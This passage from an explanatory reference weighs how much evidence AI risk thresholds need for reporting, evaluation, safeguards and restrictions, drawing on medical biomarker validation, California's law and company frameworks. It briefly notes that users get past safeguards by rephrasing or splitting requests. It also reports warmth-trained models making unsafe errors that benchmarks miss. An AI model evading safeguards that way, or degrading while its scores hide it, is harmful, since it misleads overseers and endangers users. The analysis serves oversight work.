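This stops being true if the test costs more than $684,000, or if harm is so rare that even a flagged model isn't worth restricting. In the second case, the result wouldn't change the decision, so the money spent on the test would be wasted.

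### Standards from medicine

Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models. Medicine has a more developed approach to deciding when a measurement is good enough to act on. It uses biomarkers, which are measurable signs of processes in the body; blood pressure is one example. In *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010), a report requested by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an Institute of Medicine committee recommended evaluating each biomarker in three steps.

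In analytical validation, evaluators check how well the test measures the biomarker, including whether different laboratories get the same result and how imprecise the test is at the cut-off where a decision changes. In qualification, they check whether the biomarker is linked to the disease and whether treatments that change the biomarker also change patients' health. The link is more likely to hold in general if it persists across several treatments. In utilization, they judge whether this evidence is enough for the proposed use. A researcher exploring an idea needs less evidence than a company that wants to use blood pressure instead of deaths as the outcome of a drug trial.

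The committee wanted experts to begin the first two steps without a particular use in mind. This is a good rule for AI indicators too, because someone who already favors a law may judge the evidence for its threshold too leniently.

Qualification transfers badly from drug research to AI harms. Drug researchers can usually wait to see how patients fare, but no one can run a trial whose outcome is a pandemic. For the worst AI harms, researchers will have to measure a nearer outcome instead, such as uplift on a safe task or the number of small intrusions. The final step then has to include a judgment about how far that outcome is from the harm.

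Medicine also has rules for reporting. According to the *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, many reviews have found that studies of medical prediction models leave out information that readers need, such as which patients a model is meant for or even what it contains. The 2015 TRIPOD statement addressed this with a 22-item checklist. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated this guidance to cover models that use machine learning.

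A checklist makes a study's faults easier to find, though it can't fix them. A reporting rule for AI indicators could require confidence intervals, which Anthropic left out when it reported uplift ratios just under its warning level. It could also require the version of each test, the number of attempts, and the other entries on the claim form for OpenAI's cyber tests.

### A standard for each use

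The table below is this reference's own synthesis, not an official standard. The time limits in particular are judgments, and reasonable people would choose different ones.

| Use of the indicator | Costlier error | Minimum evidence | Who should check it | When the validation expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a report | Missing a dangerous model | Developers can measure the indicator consistently, and it is related to capability | The agency that receives the reports | After one year |
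| Requiring an evaluation | Missing a dangerous model, unless the evaluation is very expensive | The indicator picks out dangerous models better than chance in a sample that includes models below the threshold | The regulator, using its own sample | After one year, or when a dangerous model turns up below the threshold |
| Requiring safeguards | Missing a dangerous model if the possible harm is severe, and burdening a harmless one if it is minor | Repeated tests classify the model the same way, experiments can't rule out a dangerous amount of uplift, and the safeguards work against determined users | Outside experts who can rerun the tests | After six months, or when the developer changes the model or the test |
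| Restricting release or training | Stopping a harmless model if the restriction lasts, and releasing a dangerous one if nobody can recall it | Experiments or incidents show dangerous uplift, the main links in the risk model have passed tests on new data, and attackers couldn't easily switch to another model | A public panel with no financial stake, which publishes its reasons | After three months, unless the panel renews the restriction |

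By the table's standard, adding safeguards requires only that experiments have failed to rule out danger. Companies already act on about this much evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Active Site's trial, which included that model, later found no clear uplift in the laboratory. Anthropic's decision may still have been right, because the trial couldn't exclude a doubling of the success rate and the main drawback of the safeguards is that some legitimate biologists don't get answers. But if a larger trial had excluded even a small gain, keeping the safeguards on that model would be hard to justify.

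Restrictions need positive evidence of danger because they are more burdensome than safeguards and may achieve less. The exception is a model that anyone will be able to download. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot recall such a model after release, whereas a mistaken three-month delay sets them back three months. A panel could reasonably order one delay on the evidence needed for safeguards, then require the full evidence needed for restrictions before renewing it.

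When a validation expires, someone has to review the evidence again. Required reports, evaluations and safeguards should continue during the review, because dropping them by default risks the more serious error. A restriction should lapse, but the panel should be able to extend it if the company doesn't cooperate. Otherwise, a restricted company would have a reason to withhold the data that the panel needs for a renewal.

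No table will satisfy everyone, because people estimate the risk differently. Someone who believes the next model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe will find the bar for restrictions recklessly high, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will think even the bar for safeguards is too low. But they can use the table to focus their disagreement on the probability and the consequences, which they can at least partly investigate.

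### Two thresholds against the table

California's law uses its threshold of 10^26 operations mainly to decide who must publish safety frameworks and report incidents, a use that belongs in the first row. The threshold meets the standard for that use because developers can calculate their training compute, and over a wide range more compute goes with more capability. It doesn't yet meet the standard for requiring evaluations, since nobody knows how many dangerous models are below it. A legislature could still require cheap evaluations for a year while a regulator tests a sample of smaller models, because being wrong would do little harm. The threshold falls far short of the standard for restricting releases.

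The state reviews the threshold annually, which fits the expiry date in the table, and algorithmic progress makes a longer interval unwise. The California report recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold. Lowering the threshold won't help if compute stops separating capable models from weak ones.

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity triggers safeguards, so the third row applies. The threshold does poorly on repeated tests. If GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex were equally able and their attempts at CVE-Bench were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one more than half the time. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted evaluators to measure this imprecision at the cut-off.

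The threshold is better supported on uplift. OpenAI took good results on its tests to mean only that the danger could not be ruled out, which is all the table requires. It is less clear whether the safeguards work, because Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

In an outside check, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, yet only OpenAI had a cyber threshold that required safeguards. This doesn't settle much, because the network and OpenAI's tests may measure different skills, or the two companies may have treated equally dangerous models differently. An outside expert would need to run both sets of tests on both models to find out. Until then, OpenAI is right to keep its safeguards, because the evidence is incomplete and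 the possible harm is severe.

OpenAI's use of its Critical threshold requires more validation. In the 2025 version of the framework that Bengio and colleagues summarize, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until its safeguards and security meet a stated standard. OpenAI itself decides when this restriction on training applies. A public panel would be a better judge because it wouldn't bear the losses from a false alarm.

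### Outside checks on company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken mostly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best practice in the industry for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

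The part of the assessment most relevant to validation is risk analysis, which scores companies on whether they have said how much risk they will accept and tied their thresholds to that level. The median score was 17 percent, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An outsider can't check whether a capability threshold keeps risk at an acceptable level if the company hasn't said what level is acceptable.

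Stelling and colleagues found little independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who work for the company but not for the team they examine. Most companies also kept the right to decide case by case by using phrases such as "may consider".

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also depend on a standard that one of the researchers helped propose, so a company that disagrees with that standard will dispute its score. But a threshold that rests on an undefined level of risk would probably fail any standard for outside checking.

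New laws may at first make this worse. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Each fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the heavier duties. To avoid even this fine, a company can write a vaguer framework, which is harder to violate. The law would be more useful for validation if it also required companies to publish the evidence behind each threshold.

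In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies followed their frameworks, and that no standardized external audits existed. The California report had noted in June 2025 that Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits. An audit helps with validation only if it covers the thresholds, because an auditor could confirm that a company ran every promised test and applied every promised safeguard without learning whether the tests predict harm.

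Outside evaluators in 2026 have mostly examined models or incidents. METR visited OpenAI to study the Hugging Face intrusion, and the UK AI Security Institute measures what models can do. Neither checked how a company had derived its thresholds. Evaluators who worked inside a company all year would see more than visitors do, but like METR, they would depend on the company's goodwill for access unless a law guaranteed it.

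### When to validate again

The Institute of Medicine's committee found that earlier systems for evaluating biomarkers had no explicit process for reevaluating them. It wanted expert panels to review each biomarker continually, with the power to withdraw approval, explain more carefully how to use it, or approve it for a new use. With AI, scheduled reviews alone won't be enough, because a single release can change the evidence overnight. Some changes should trigger a review immediately, and the kind of change determines which link needs testing.

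A change in the models mostly affects measurement. Retraining can change a model's behavior without changing its scores. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A test also needs replacing when most new models score near the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish between them. A compute threshold may need revising when a model below it outperforms typical models above it.

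A change in access can make an old model more dangerous without changing its capability test scores. The developer may release it for download, cut its price or connect it to new tools, or someone may publish a reliable way around its safeguards. Evaluators then need to find out who can now use the capability and whether the safeguards still prevent misuse, but they don't need to repeat the capability test.

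Attackers and defenders change how much harm a model's abilities lead to. If criminal groups start using AI agents for a crime they used to commit by hand, the old estimate of the number of attempts is out of date. If software companies patch the flaws that a model is good at finding, its score may overstate the danger. Regulators should be as willing to relax a duty when defenses improve as to tighten it when criminals adopt AI, or companies will have little reason to report evidence that the danger has fallen.

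Some triggers can be numerical. For example, the prediction on the claim form is that each flagged model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious intrusion within a year. If four or more of the first ten flagged models do so, the prediction is probably too low, because that would happen only about 1.3 percent of the time if it were right. If none of the ten does, there is no reason to reopen the question, because that would happen 35 percent of the time. This is why the trigger on the form for harmless models is set at 30. A fixed trigger will therefore detect an indicator that understates the danger much sooner than one that exaggerates it. This is another reason to use expiry dates, since a record of harmless models may take years to reach the trigger.

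Whoever revises a threshold should publish the old version, the new one and the evidence for the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a record of the reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company weakened a commitment because it learned that the risk was smaller than it had feared or because it found the safeguard inconvenient.
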